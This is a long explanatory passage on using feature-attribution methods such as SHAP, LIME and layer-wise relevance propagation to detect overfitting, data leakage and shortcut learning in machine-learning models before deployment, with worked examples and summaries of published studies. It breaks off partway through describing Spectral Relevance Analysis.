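# Explanation methods as a debugging step before deployment: how reliably they reveal model weaknesses

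## Debugging with explanations: the procedure and the terms

Explanation methods help people understand why a trained machine-learning model produces its outputs. Most of them score how much each input contributed to a prediction, and engineers use these scores to look for defects before deploying the model. This resembles ordinary software debugging, except that the model learned the faulty rule from data, and the rule may give correct answers on nearly every example the engineer has.

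In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a lender has trained a model on 50,000 past loans to predict which applicants will default. The model is right on 88% of the loans it was not trained on, and the engineer must decide whether to release it. The accuracy figure alone is not enough to decide, because a model with this accuracy could have any of several quite different faults.

### What a held-out test catches

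The 88% comes from held-out data, which is data from the same source as the training data but not used in training. Here, the engineer held out a random fifth of the loans. Shifted data comes from a different source or distribution, such as next year's applicants or the customers of a bank the lender has just bought. Researchers call such data "out-of-distribution", or OOD.

Overfitting means learning patterns in the training sample that do not hold in new data from the same source. Suppose the loan table includes customer numbers, and a few borrowers with neighbouring numbers happened to default. A flexible model can memorise that range of numbers. The pattern fails on the held-out loans, so accuracy might be 99% on the training loans but 88% on the held-out ones. The engineer can tell from this gap that the model has overfitted, but not which feature is responsible.

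Leakage, which is harder to see, is information about the label that reaches the model's inputs but will be missing or invalid in use. The lender exported its table after the loans had ended, and one column counts calls from the collections department, which called defaulters many times. The count is zero for everybody on the day they apply, so in service the model would rate far too many people as safe. Testing on the held-out loans doesn't reveal this, because they come from the same export and the column helps there just as much as it did in training.

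A shortcut, also called a "spurious signal", is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but has no stable link to it. For example, one broker may have spent the years covered by the data advertising to people in financial trouble. The broker's code then predicts default, and a random split puts the broker's loans in the training and test sets in about equal proportion, so the rule works in both. Once the advertising stops, the model rejects good applicants who come through that broker. Loans made after the change would expose the fault, but the engineer does not have them yet.

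In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) deliberately built a shortcut of this kind. They took a standard collection of film-review sentences, deleted every negative one that contained the word "movie", and trained the language model BERT on the rest, so that "movie" always appeared with a positive label. On test sentences containing the word, accuracy fell to 47.5%, about what guessing would give. But the word occurs in fewer than 3.3% of the sentences, so if the model gets 90% of the others right, the shortcut lowers its overall accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points. A held-out set with the same deletion would show no drop.

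### From an explanation to a repair

After training and the held-out test, the engineer computes explanations for a number of predictions and inspects them. The choice of predictions matters a good deal. In the "movie" data, a random sample of twenty sentences has roughly an even chance of including one with the word, and the engineer would need about ninety for a 95% chance. Concentrating on the model's mistakes does not help much either, because a shortcut makes held-out predictions correct. Idahl and colleagues criticise earlier experiments for avoiding this difficulty by showing people only the affected examples.

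Inspection should lead to a hypothesis about a fault, and the engineer needs knowledge from outside the model to form one. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a company that was building detectors of drivers' facial expressions from video. Heat maps showed that its smile detector focused on the mouth, as its engineers wanted. Its detector of raised cheeks also focused on the mouth, which suggested that it had learned a shortcut, since people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile.

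The next step is to test the hypothesis without relying on the explanation that prompted it. Our lender's engineer can swap the broker code in held-out applications, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the predictions change. Loans whose outcomes differ from what the broker code would predict provide an even better test. To check the suspected leak, someone has to find out when the collections column gets its value, which requires no experiment on the model.

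The engineer may repair the model by dropping a column, correcting the data, collecting more data, or retraining with an explanation penalty, a term in the training loss that penalizes attributions a person judges wrong. That person sometimes records the judgement as a human rationale, the words or image regions they mark as the reason for a label. The engineer then retests the model. A successful repair can lower held-out accuracy, because the shortcut also worked on the held-out data, so the engineer needs shifted data, or at least examples on which the shortcut fails, to see any gain.

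### Shapley values, worked for two features

The scores in question are feature attributions: one number per input feature, for how much it contributed to one prediction. The best-known kind comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides the winnings of a game among its players. For a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be added, and SHAP is a family of methods that compute or estimate these values. In the notation of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, the value for feature *i* is

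$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all M features, S is any subset of N that excludes *i*, and f_x(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The term in square brackets is the change in the expected prediction when *i* is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

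Suppose the loan model has two features, the applicant's debt (A) and the broker code (B). For one applicant, it predicts a default probability of 0.30 with neither feature known, 0.40 with only A known, 0.50 with only B known and 0.70 with both known. The features can be added in two orders, A then B or B then A, and each order has a weight of one half.

| Order of adding | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
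|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The two averages sum to 0.40, the difference between 0.30 and 0.70. The order matters because the features interact. Together they raise the prediction by 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects, and averaging gives each feature half of that extra 0.10.

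So the broker code accounts for more of this prediction than the applicant's debt does, which gives the engineer a reason to investigate it. But the 0.25 doesn't show whether the code is a sound predictor. It would be the same if the broker's customers were riskier for some lasting reason, in which case the model would be right to use the code. An attribution describes only how the model uses a feature, and whether that use will still work when circumstances change depends on facts about lending.

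Lundberg and Lee recommend Shapley values partly because these are consistent, meaning that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes to give that feature a larger effect. The importance measures in popular decision-tree software lacked this property. In a small example with fever and cough as inputs, Lundberg and Lee changed a tree so that a cough raised its output further, and the standard measures then gave cough less importance. An engineer using such a measure to compare two versions of a model could easily conclude that a suspect feature had lost influence when it had gained some.

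Computing the formula directly takes a lot of computation because the number of groups doubles with each added feature and exceeds a billion at thirty features. For tree models, Lundberg and Lee give an exact algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the trees. For other models, software usually estimates the values from a sample of groups or orderings.

### Background data

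Most models cannot run with a feature left blank, so SHAP software fills in each absent feature with values from a set of reference examples, called the background data. It then runs the model on the filled-in rows and averages the results. The 0.30 above, the prediction with neither feature known, is therefore the model's average prediction over the background data.

The attributions therefore depend on the engineer's choice of background data as well as on the model. If the engineer had used only repaid loans, with an average prediction of 0.10, the attributions for the same applicant and model would have to sum to 0.60. Shapley values explain why a prediction differs from the background average, so a reader needs to know the background data to interpret them properly.

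The tree algorithm can work without a separate reference set. When a tree splits on an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the number of training examples that went down it. Other ways of removing a feature can yield different scores. The methods differ mainly in whether the filled-in values preserve correlations with the remaining features.

### Other types of explanation

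Tests of debugging also use several other methods. Some are black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools also use its gradients or internal activations.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a black-box method. It makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model's coefficients serve as attributions. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same input can give different attributions. One firm in the study by Bhatt and colleagues found that LIME's explanations conflicted with human intuition and Shapley values did not, but that alone does not show which method reflected the model more accurately.

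An input gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes as one input value changes very slightly. A heat map of these gradients over an image's pixels is one kind of saliency map, the general name for a feature attribution on an image. Gradients describe how the model responds to tiny changes, and it may respond quite differently to a large one, such as the removal of an object from the picture.

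Integrated gradients address part of that problem. The method moves in small steps from a baseline, often an all-black image, to the real input and averages the gradients along the way. It then multiplies each average by the total change in that input value. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, so the baseline plays much the same role as background data in SHAP.

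Occlusion is cruder and easier to understand. It covers one patch of the image with a grey square, runs the model again, records how far the prediction drops, and repeats this for the next patch. It needs no access to the model's internals, but grey squares like these may never have appeared in the training data.

Concept activation, or TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), uses concepts the user chooses, such as "stripes". The user collects examples with and without stripes, and a linear classifier finds the direction in the model's internal activations that separates the two groups. The score for a class such as "zebra" is the fraction of its images for which a small step in that direction raises the model's output for the class.

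Influence methods rank training examples instead of features. They estimate how the model's loss on one prediction would change if a given training example carried slightly more weight, which can help the engineer find mislabeled examples or near-copies of a test case. An insurer that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed wanted to find the past drivers most relevant to a given customer, but many of the top-ranked drivers were outliers that influenced the predictions for every customer.

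### Who uses explanations

Bhatt and colleagues provide early evidence that organisations use these tools mainly for debugging. They interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations, and the others described how their organisations had deployed explanations. Machine-learning engineers were the most common readers, ahead of domain experts such as loan officers, and few explanations reached the people affected by a model's decisions. Feature attribution was the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form.

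One firm in the study, which worked with financial institutions, had a routine much like the imagined lender's. Data scientists trained a credit model to the accuracy they wanted, and before launch risk analysts reviewed its Shapley values to check that it used the features a human would use. This review tests whether the model agrees with expert intuition. It will quickly catch a model that relies on a collections column, but it could also count against a model that has learned a sound pattern the experts did not know. Most of the organisations that had deployed explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most.

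Later surveys find the same tools in wide use. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the firms using AI used some explainability method. Feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%) were the most common. The survey did not establish how many firms used the results to find faults.

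Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked more direct questions of 34 users of explanation methods, most of them academics. Feature attribution was again the most popular class, at 70.6%, and 52.9% wanted to debug or improve a model. The same share chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. Three quarters said that explanations helped them significantly or moderately. But 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and nearly a quarter had not evaluated correctness at all, so it is hard to know how much the explanations helped.

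People who work with text models seem less satisfied with explanation methods. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025). Eight used SHAP, seven used LIME and six used gradient methods. Eleven of the 15 considered their methods insufficient for their goals. Not all engineers use explanations when a model fails. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) describes practitioners who relied on experiment logs, print statements and small-scale tests, including one who had a script that wrote the details of every failure into a table.

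### Detection, false alarms and the benefit of repair

Popularity and satisfaction are weak evidence that the procedure works. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves a decision. They prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction does not help an ideal reasoner who already has both and knows how they relate to the truth. Engineers are not ideal reasoners, and an explanation may help them notice what they would otherwise overlook. Whether it helps the engineer at the lender is an empirical matter that depends on the answers to three questions.

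1. Does the tool flag a real fault? Experimenters can measure this with a planted fault, a defect that they put into a model on purpose so that they know the right diagnosis. The "movie" shortcut is one.
2. Does it stay silent when there is no fault? A false alarm is an explanation that points to a fault the model does not have. In one common experimental design that Idahl and colleagues describe, participants see only a model with a known bug, and a tool that made every model look broken would do very well. Suppose that 10 models in 100 have a serious fault, and that a tool flags 8 of those 10 along with 27 of the 90 sound ones. Fewer than a quarter of its 35 warnings would then be right.
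3. Does acting on the explanation improve the model? A correct diagnosis is of little use if the retrained model merely finds another shortcut. The direct test is to compare the model before and after the repair, on shifted data as well as on held-out data.

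## Finding overfitting with SHAP values

SHAP values are calculated from the model's predictions without using the true labels, so they would stay the same if every label in the test data were wrong. An overfitted model uses memorised noise in the same way as it uses a sound pattern. To tell the two apart, the engineer needs labels or a second sample of data, and usually both.

### An example with four patients

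Suppose a hospital trains a decision tree to predict which patients will be readmitted, and the tree splits only on the patient number. The four training patients have numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40 and labels 1, 0, 1 and 0, where 1 means readmitted. The tree splits at 15, 25 and 35 and predicts all four labels correctly. Its average prediction is 0.5, so with these patients as background data, the SHAP values of the patient number are +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5.

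Four new patients arrive with the numbers 12, 22, 32 and 42. They get the same predictions and the same SHAP values, but their labels turn out to be 1, 1, 0 and 0.

| | Training patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value of patient number | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation of SHAP value with label | 1 | 0 |
| Mean squared loss when always predicting 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
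| Mean squared loss of the tree | 0 | 0.50 |

Most summary charts show a feature's importance as its mean absolute SHAP value, which is the same in both columns. The rows that differ are all calculated using the labels. On the new patients, the feature makes the predictions worse, raising the squared loss from 0.25, the loss from a constant guess, to 0.50.

An engineer who saw this chart would probably still find the fault, because a patient number obviously should not predict readmission. But if the tree had memorised noise in a blood test, the chart would look the same and nobody would object.

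### Is SHAP biased towards features with many values?

Trees are especially prone to memorising features like the patient number. At each node, the training algorithm picks the split that best separates the labels of the rows there, and a feature with many distinct values offers more places to split. Deep trees contain many nodes with only a few rows. In a node with four patients, two of them readmitted, a random number that differs for every patient has a one in three chance of separating the two groups perfectly with a single threshold, compared with one in eight for a random yes/no feature.

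The standard importance score for random forests, mean decrease in impurity (MDI), adds up how much each feature's splits improve the separation of the training labels, including improvements that occur only by chance. Simulations show that SHAP can have the same problem, contrary to a common claim. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, generated 120 rows with one continuous feature and four categorical ones, which had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None of the features was related to the label, yet SHAP clearly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. In a second simulation, only the two-category feature mattered, with a 0.35 chance of a positive label in one category and 0.65 in the other. MDI gave this feature the lowest score of the five on average. SHAP did somewhat better, but still inflated the scores of the noise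 features.

Tree depth makes a large difference. In *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) simulated 1,000 rows with 50 features. The first feature had two distinct values, the second three, and so on up to 51. Five of the first ten features affected the label, and the other 45 were noise. They scored each importance measure by its AUC (area under the curve), here the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature ranks above a randomly chosen noise feature. Guessing gives 0.5.

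On the classification task, SHAP's AUC was only 0.55 when the trees could grow until a leaf held a single row, and 0.68 when each leaf had to hold at least 100 rows. With the same change, MDI's AUC rose from 0.12, far worse than guessing, to 0.63. In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues took measurements from the fruit fly genome, kept five features as relevant, shuffled the others and simulated the labels. SHAP's AUC was 0.82 with deep trees and 0.91 with shallow ones.

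Li and colleagues also proved a bound that fits this pattern. For trees with maximum depth *d* and at least *m* rows per leaf, trained on *n* rows and *p* features, the expected total MDI of all noise features is at most a constant times *d* log(*np*)/*m*. The proof covers only MDI, so the evidence on depth for SHAP comes from the simulation. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) cites later work that found the preference for many-valued features in tree-based models other than random forests.

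Whether this counts as a bias depends on what the scores are meant to explain. In 2020 Loecher said that non-zero scores for noise features breach one of SHAP's defining properties, but this is hard to defend because the forest does use those features. *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (Loecher, 2023) gives a better account. Forests split on many-valued features more often and nearer the top of the tree, so the high scores describe the model correctly, but they aren't evidence of what causes readmission or what will predict it next year. For an engineer looking for faults, a high score for the patient number correctly identifies one. But a plausible feature such as age can also get part of its score from having many values.

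### Comparing in-sample and held-out SHAP values

The most direct remedy is to compute SHAP values on rows that the model did not train on. Random forests make this easy because each tree trains on a random sample of rows drawn with replacement. This leaves out a little over a third of the rows, which are called "out-of-bag" for that tree.

The example of the four patients shows why this is not enough. The mean absolute SHAP value was 0.50 on the new patients too. Loecher found the same thing with a random forest that predicted survival on the *Titanic* from age, sex, class and passenger ID. The ID received a sizeable SHAP score and kept much of it on the out-of-bag rows. When Loecher scrambled the IDs, the scores barely changed, which is strong evidence that they reflected memorised noise.

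One fix is to multiply each SHAP value by the label, coded 0 or 1, before averaging. A useful feature raises predictions for the positive cases, so its average stays above zero, while a noise feature's effects cancel out. The patient number averages 0.25 on the training patients and 0 on the new ones. Loecher reported that on the *Titanic* data, this weighting removed the ID's spurious contribution from the out-of-bag rows.

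The 2023 paper replaces the weighting with a correction called shrunk SHAP, which has five steps:

1. Split the data into two parts, A and B.
2. Train one forest on A and a separate forest on B.
3. Compute SHAP values for the rows of B with both forests. The values from forest B are in-sample, and those from forest A are held-out.
4. For each feature *j*, fit a line through the origin that predicts the held-out values from the in-sample values.
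5. Multiply the in-sample values by the slope of that line.

$$\text{SHAP}_j^{\text{out}}=\beta_j\,\text{SHAP}_j^{\text{in}}+u,\qquad \text{SHAP}_j^{\text{shrunk}}=\hat\beta_j\,\text{SHAP}_j^{\text{in}}$$

Here *u* is the error of the fit. The labels affect the score through the second forest, which was trained on different patients. The slope is close to 1 and the score hardly changes if both forests found the same pattern, but the slope is close to 0 if each memorised the noise in its own training data.

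In the hospital example, a tree trained on the four new patients would predict 1, 1, 0, 0, so its in-sample SHAP values would be +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5. The original tree's values for the same patients are +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, −0.5. The slope between the two sets is zero, so the patient number's score falls to zero.

In a simulation with 240 rows and one informative feature, the in-sample SHAP values explained 91% of the variance in the held-out SHAP values for that feature, but 5% or less for each of the four noise features. Loecher suggests using the strength of this relationship to test individual features for overfitting. An engineer can avoid training two forests by comparing in-bag with out-of-bag values within a single forest, which gave similar results in the simulations.

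Loecher then repeated the test with 50 features. Plain SHAP had an AUC of 0.66, SHAP computed only on out-of-bag rows had 0.73, and shrunk SHAP had 0.89. For one *Titanic* passenger, the ID was the second-largest influence on the predicted chance of survival under plain SHAP, and passenger class was a distant fourth. After the correction, the ID's contribution was tiny.

A later replication was much less favourable. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, used the same recipe for the data and obtained 0.82 for plain SHAP, 0.79 for shrunk SHAP and 0.85 for out-of-bag SHAP, so shrinking made the ranking slightly worse. Leaf size is one likely reason. Loecher let trees grow until a leaf held one row, while Zhu and colleagues, under their general protocol, chose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 rows, which would leave less memorised noise to remove. They also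 averaged over only 5 repetitions, against Loecher's 100, so a difference of 0.03 may be partly chance. Shrinking probably helps a lot when the trees are very deep and little or not at all otherwise.

The method can also fail if the same patient has rows in both parts of the data, because a memorised patient number will then look like a stable pattern. With little data, the two forests may differ on a valid but weak feature, and the correction will shrink that feature's scores too. After shrinking, the scores no longer add up to the prediction. Loecher restores the sum by multiplying every score by the original total divided by the shrunk total. When every slope is close to zero, so is the shrunk total, and dividing by it makes the rescaled scores least reliable for a model that has learned nothing.

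Zhu and colleagues propose a different check, which needs neither labels nor new rows once the tree exists. They keep the tree's splits fixed and add a small number of imaginary patients with unknown labels to its leaves. If a leaf holds *N* training rows, *n* of them positive, then *m* imaginary rows turn its predicted probability *n*/*N* into a range:

$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\ \frac{n+m}{N+m}\right]$$

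Adding one imaginary row to a leaf with 20 positives among 60 rows barely changes its probability, from 0.333 to either 0.328 or 0.344. In a leaf with only one patient, who is positive, the probability can range from 0.5 to 1. SHAP values are weighted sums of the leaf probabilities, so an algorithm can find the placement of imaginary rows that changes a feature's score the most. In the four-patient tree, adding one imaginary patient can lower the first patient's SHAP value from 0.5 to 0.125.

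For random forests on four real datasets, the width of these intervals agreed well with how much the SHAP values varied when Zhu and colleagues retrained the model on 100 resampled versions of the data (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.92). The agreement was weaker for single trees (0.36 to 0.57). For forests, the intervals are therefore a substitute for repeated retraining that takes less computation. They did little to improve the detection of noise features. Ranking features by the low end of the interval gave an AUC of 0.83, against 0.82 for plain SHAP. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals are not an out-of-sample check. A rare disease may also end up in small leaves and get a wide interval even though its effect is real.

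### Attributing the loss instead of the prediction

Another approach keeps the Shapley formula but changes the quantity it divides. Instead of the prediction, it divides the model's loss, which depends on the label. Madakkatel and Hyppönen (2024), in *LLpowershap*, define the value of a group of features *S* as

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x_S,X_{\bar S}),y\bigr)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f(X),Y)\bigr]$$

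where ℓ is the loss, *x_S* holds the patient's own values for the features in *S*, and the background data supply the remaining values. The second term is the model's average loss and cancels out of the Shapley values. The engineer computes these values for each held-out row and averages them without taking absolute values, because the sign now matters. A negative average means that the feature reduced the loss, and a positive one means that it did harm. (Madakkatel and Hyppönen flip the sign so that larger is better.) For tree models, the exact algorithm that Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020 can attribute the loss as well as the prediction.

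SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which Covert and colleagues introduced in 2020, also attributes the loss, but for a whole dataset. It averages the model's predictions over the missing features and then computes the loss of that average. With the patient number missing, the average prediction is 0.5 and the squared loss is 0.25, so on the new patients the feature adds 0.25 to the loss. The formula above instead computes a loss for each filled-in prediction and then averages the losses. The filled-in predictions are 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so the average loss without the feature is 0.50, the same as with it, and the feature contributes nothing on average on the new patients. Both methods show that the feature's benefit on the training patients has vanished, but only SAGE shows that the feature did worse than a constant guess.

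Loss attributions computed on the training rows would make the patient number appear to reduce the loss, so this method needs unseen data. In Madakkatel and Hyppönen's simulations, the loss-based scores of noise features were roughly 1.5 to 4 times smaller on unseen rows than on training rows, while the scores of informative features did not shrink in this way. Scores from validation data used to decide when to stop training also worked less well than scores from a separate test set.

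Computation time is a practical obstacle. The exact tree algorithm slows down as the background data grow, and Madakkatel and Hyppönen limited their background data to 1,024 rows. Loecher mostly set SAGE aside in 2023, partly because the available code was extremely slow. A few badly mispredicted patients can also dominate an average of logistic losses, so the engineer should check the distribution of the individual values.

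### Correlating SHAP values with the label

ParShap is simpler, and an engineer can compute it from SHAP values that already exist. Samuele Mazzanti, a data scientist, proposed it in a blog post, and at least one Python library now includes it. It measures the partial correlation between a feature's SHAP values and the label, meaning the correlation that remains after removing what the other features' SHAP values can account for:

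$$\text{ParShap}_j=\operatorname{corr}\bigl(\phi_j-\hat\phi_j,\ y-\hat y\bigr)$$

The terms with hats are the predictions of two linear regressions that use the SHAP values of all the other features as inputs. One predicts the feature's SHAP values φ_j, and the other predicts the label *y*. The engineer computes this number once on the training set and once on the test set, then plots one against the other. According to the library's documentation, *plot_parshap*, features below the diagonal did worse on the test set than on the training set. The patient number is the only feature in its model, so there are no others to adjust for, and its value would fall from 1 on the training set to 0 on the test set.

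Correlation ignores scale, so a feature that moves predictions by a thousandth of a percentage point can fall as far below the diagonal as one that decides every case. The library therefore colours each point by the feature's importance where the model supplies one. With 100 test patients, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.1, so around five of 200 features would land 0.2 or more below their true value by chance alone. Nearly every feature also drops somewhat because the SHAP values come from a model fitted to the training labels, so how large a drop is compared with those of other features is more informative than whether there is one. Features that are strongly correlated with each other can make the partial correlations unstable.

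### Added noise features as a yardstick

With all these scores, the engineer has to decide how low is too low. Several methods set this threshold by adding features known to be useless and checking whether each real feature scores higher than those.

Powershap, the method that Madakkatel and Hyppönen built on, adds a column of uniform random numbers, trains the model and records the mean absolute SHAP value of every feature. It repeats this with new random numbers and keeps a real feature if its score is high compared with the random column's scores across the repetitions. BorutaShap makes a shuffled copy of every real feature and requires each real feature to score higher than the best copy. Shapicant shuffles the labels instead, which breaks their link to the features, and compares the real scores with those from models trained on the shuffled labels.

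LLpowershap combines the noise test with loss attribution. In each round it adds five noise columns drawn from different distributions, trains on 70% of the rows, uses 10% to decide when to stop training, and computes loss-based SHAP values on the remaining 20%. It keeps the highest noise score from each round and tests statistically whether each real feature tends to score higher. Using five noise columns was much safer than using one, which had let as many as 15 useless features pass with loss-based scores.

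Madakkatel and Hyppönen compared the methods on simulated data with 5,000 rows and 500 features. Averaged over settings with different shares of informative features, LLpowershap selected 0.88 noise features, powershap 3.92 and BorutaShap only 0.04. But BorutaShap also missed many informative features. When 165 of the 500 features were informative, it found 67 of them, while LLpowershap found 157 and powershap 154. A developer using BorutaShap for debugging would therefore have wrongly suspected 98 informative features. The simulated classes were fairly easy to separate, as Madakkatel and Hyppönen acknowledge, so the error rates on hospital records could well be higher.

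The preference for many-valued features also matters here. A column of random decimals has a different value in every row, so a deep tree can overfit to it more easily than to a yes/no feature. A yes/no feature with a small real effect could therefore score below the random column and fail the test. Shuffled copies are a fairer benchmark because each has the same values as its original, but BorutaShap loses some of this advantage by comparing every feature with the highest-scoring copy.

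### What the diagnostics add to the accuracy gap

The gap between training and test accuracy can reveal overfitting, and the SHAP-based diagnostics also identify the feature responsible. For the hospital's tree, a drop in ParShap or a zero slope points to the patient number.

The diagnostics can also help when the gap between training and test performance is hard to interpret. A random forest with fully grown trees gets nearly all its training rows right, so the gap is large even when the model predicts new cases well. Loecher argues in the 2023 paper that useless features often reduce accuracy only slightly but distort the explanations a great deal, and calls this "interpretational overfitting". Removing such a feature may therefore improve the explanations much more than the predictions.

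Simpler tests can also identify the feature. The engineer can drop it, retrain and compare the held-out loss, or keep the model and shuffle the feature's values in the test set to see whether accuracy falls. On the *Titanic* data, shuffling did not show the passenger ID as important. It did poorly in the simulation by Li and colleagues, with an AUC of 0.49 for deep trees, probably because the forest was so inaccurate that shuffling even a relevant feature made little difference. In Loecher's version, it scored 0.65, about the same as plain SHAP. Retraining without the suspect feature is more convincing because it measures the effect of removing it. This becomes slow when there are hundreds of features to check, but SHAP-based diagnostics can shorten the list.

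An engineer who drops features because of their test-set scores has used the test set to build the model, so the final accuracy has to be measured on a third set of patients. Like a plain held-out test, these comparisons also miss leaked columns and shortcuts, because on data from the same source such a feature will have a slope near 1, reduce the loss and easily beat random noise.

### Comparing SHAP values at a new site

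Before release, the hospital may have records from a second hospital where it plans to use the model, but not yet the patients' outcomes. The diagnostics above need labels or a model trained on them. Without labels, it is often impossible to compute performance measures such as accuracy (Mougan Navarro, 2025, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*). The engineer can still check whether the model uses its features differently on the new patients.

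Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, do this by training a second classifier. They compute SHAP values for held-out patients from the original source and for the unlabelled patients from the new one, then train the classifier to predict from these values which group a patient belongs to. If its AUC is close to 0.5, the two sets of explanations look alike. If it is well above 0.5, the engineer can apply SHAP to this classifier to see which features differ. Using held-out patients for the first group matters because an overfitted model could behave differently on its own training rows than on any new ones.

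Comparing SHAP values has two advantages over comparing the raw inputs. It ignores changes in features the model does not use, such as a new format for room numbers, which would cause a false alarm in a test on the inputs. It can also detect changes in how features combine. In an earlier version of the work, *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict the product of two independent features, then drew new data in which the features had a correlation of 0.2. Tests on each feature separately found no significant difference (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but tests on the SHAP values did (p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷). The SHAP values changed because each one is about half the product in this model, and the correlation raised the average product from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 rows in each sample, though, even a harmless change could produce a tiny p-value.

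SHAP values can differ even if the model has not become less accurate, for example because the second hospital has older patients, whom the model handles well. It is more dangerous when accuracy falls but the SHAP values do not change. This can happen under concept shift, where the inputs stay the same but their relation to the label changes. Mougan and colleagues state in the 2025 paper that their method cannot detect concept shift. In the 2022 paper, the SHAP values did differ under such a change, but the researchers had trained a second model on the new labels.

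The four new patients from the start of this section show the same limitation. The tree's accuracy fell from 100% in training to 50% for these patients, but their SHAP values are +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, exactly as in training, so the second classifier could do no better than guess. To detect such a drop, the hospital needs outcomes from the new site. A random sample of about 100 patients would be enough to estimate accuracy there to within ten percentage points.

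## Leaks and shortcuts that attributions have exposed

Held-out tests usually don't reveal leaks or shortcuts, so these are the faults for which engineers most need another kind of check. In several published cases, a model scored well but an explanation helped show that it relied on the wrong information. Sometimes the explanation gave the first sign of trouble, and sometimes it contributed much less because the researchers already suspected the fault or had other evidence for it.

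### A tag in the corner of the picture

In the clearest case, nobody had suspected a problem. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds a statistical summary of small image patches to a linear model. The two had almost equal average precision on horses, which measures how well a model ranks pictures with a horse above the rest. The network scored 81.6% and the Fisher vector classifier 80.5%.

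The researchers explained individual predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a white-box method. It starts from the model's output and passes that number back through the model one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here *R_j* is the relevance of unit *j* in the later layer and *z_ij* is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j*. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and two earlier units contribute 2 and 1 to it, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. The scores at the pixels form a saliency map and add up to the original output.

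The network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps concentrated on the lower left corner, where the picture carried a small copyright tag. The researchers then found similar tags on about 20% of the horse pictures in the data. Nobody had noticed this, although the collection had been a standard benchmark for almost a decade.

Two edits confirmed the fault. Erasing the tag from a horse picture stopped the Fisher vector classifier from recognising the horse but hardly changed the network's prediction. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow made the Fisher vector classifier label it "horse". These edits do not measure the model's accuracy on untagged photographs. Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the model must have used other cues too, and its attribution maps highlighted the hurdles at horse shows. It relied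 on water to identify boats, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane.

This is stronger evidence than the well-known demonstration with wolves and huskies, in which the experimenters had set up the flawed model themselves.

### Clustering the heat maps

Reading heat maps one at a time is slow, and a reader may never open the revealing one. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps for a whole class into groups:

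1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Compare every pair of maps and group the similar ones by spectral clustering.
4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues from the clustering, which indicates well-separated groups.
5. Have a person inspect the groups.

In step 3, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses the similarity

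$$s_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

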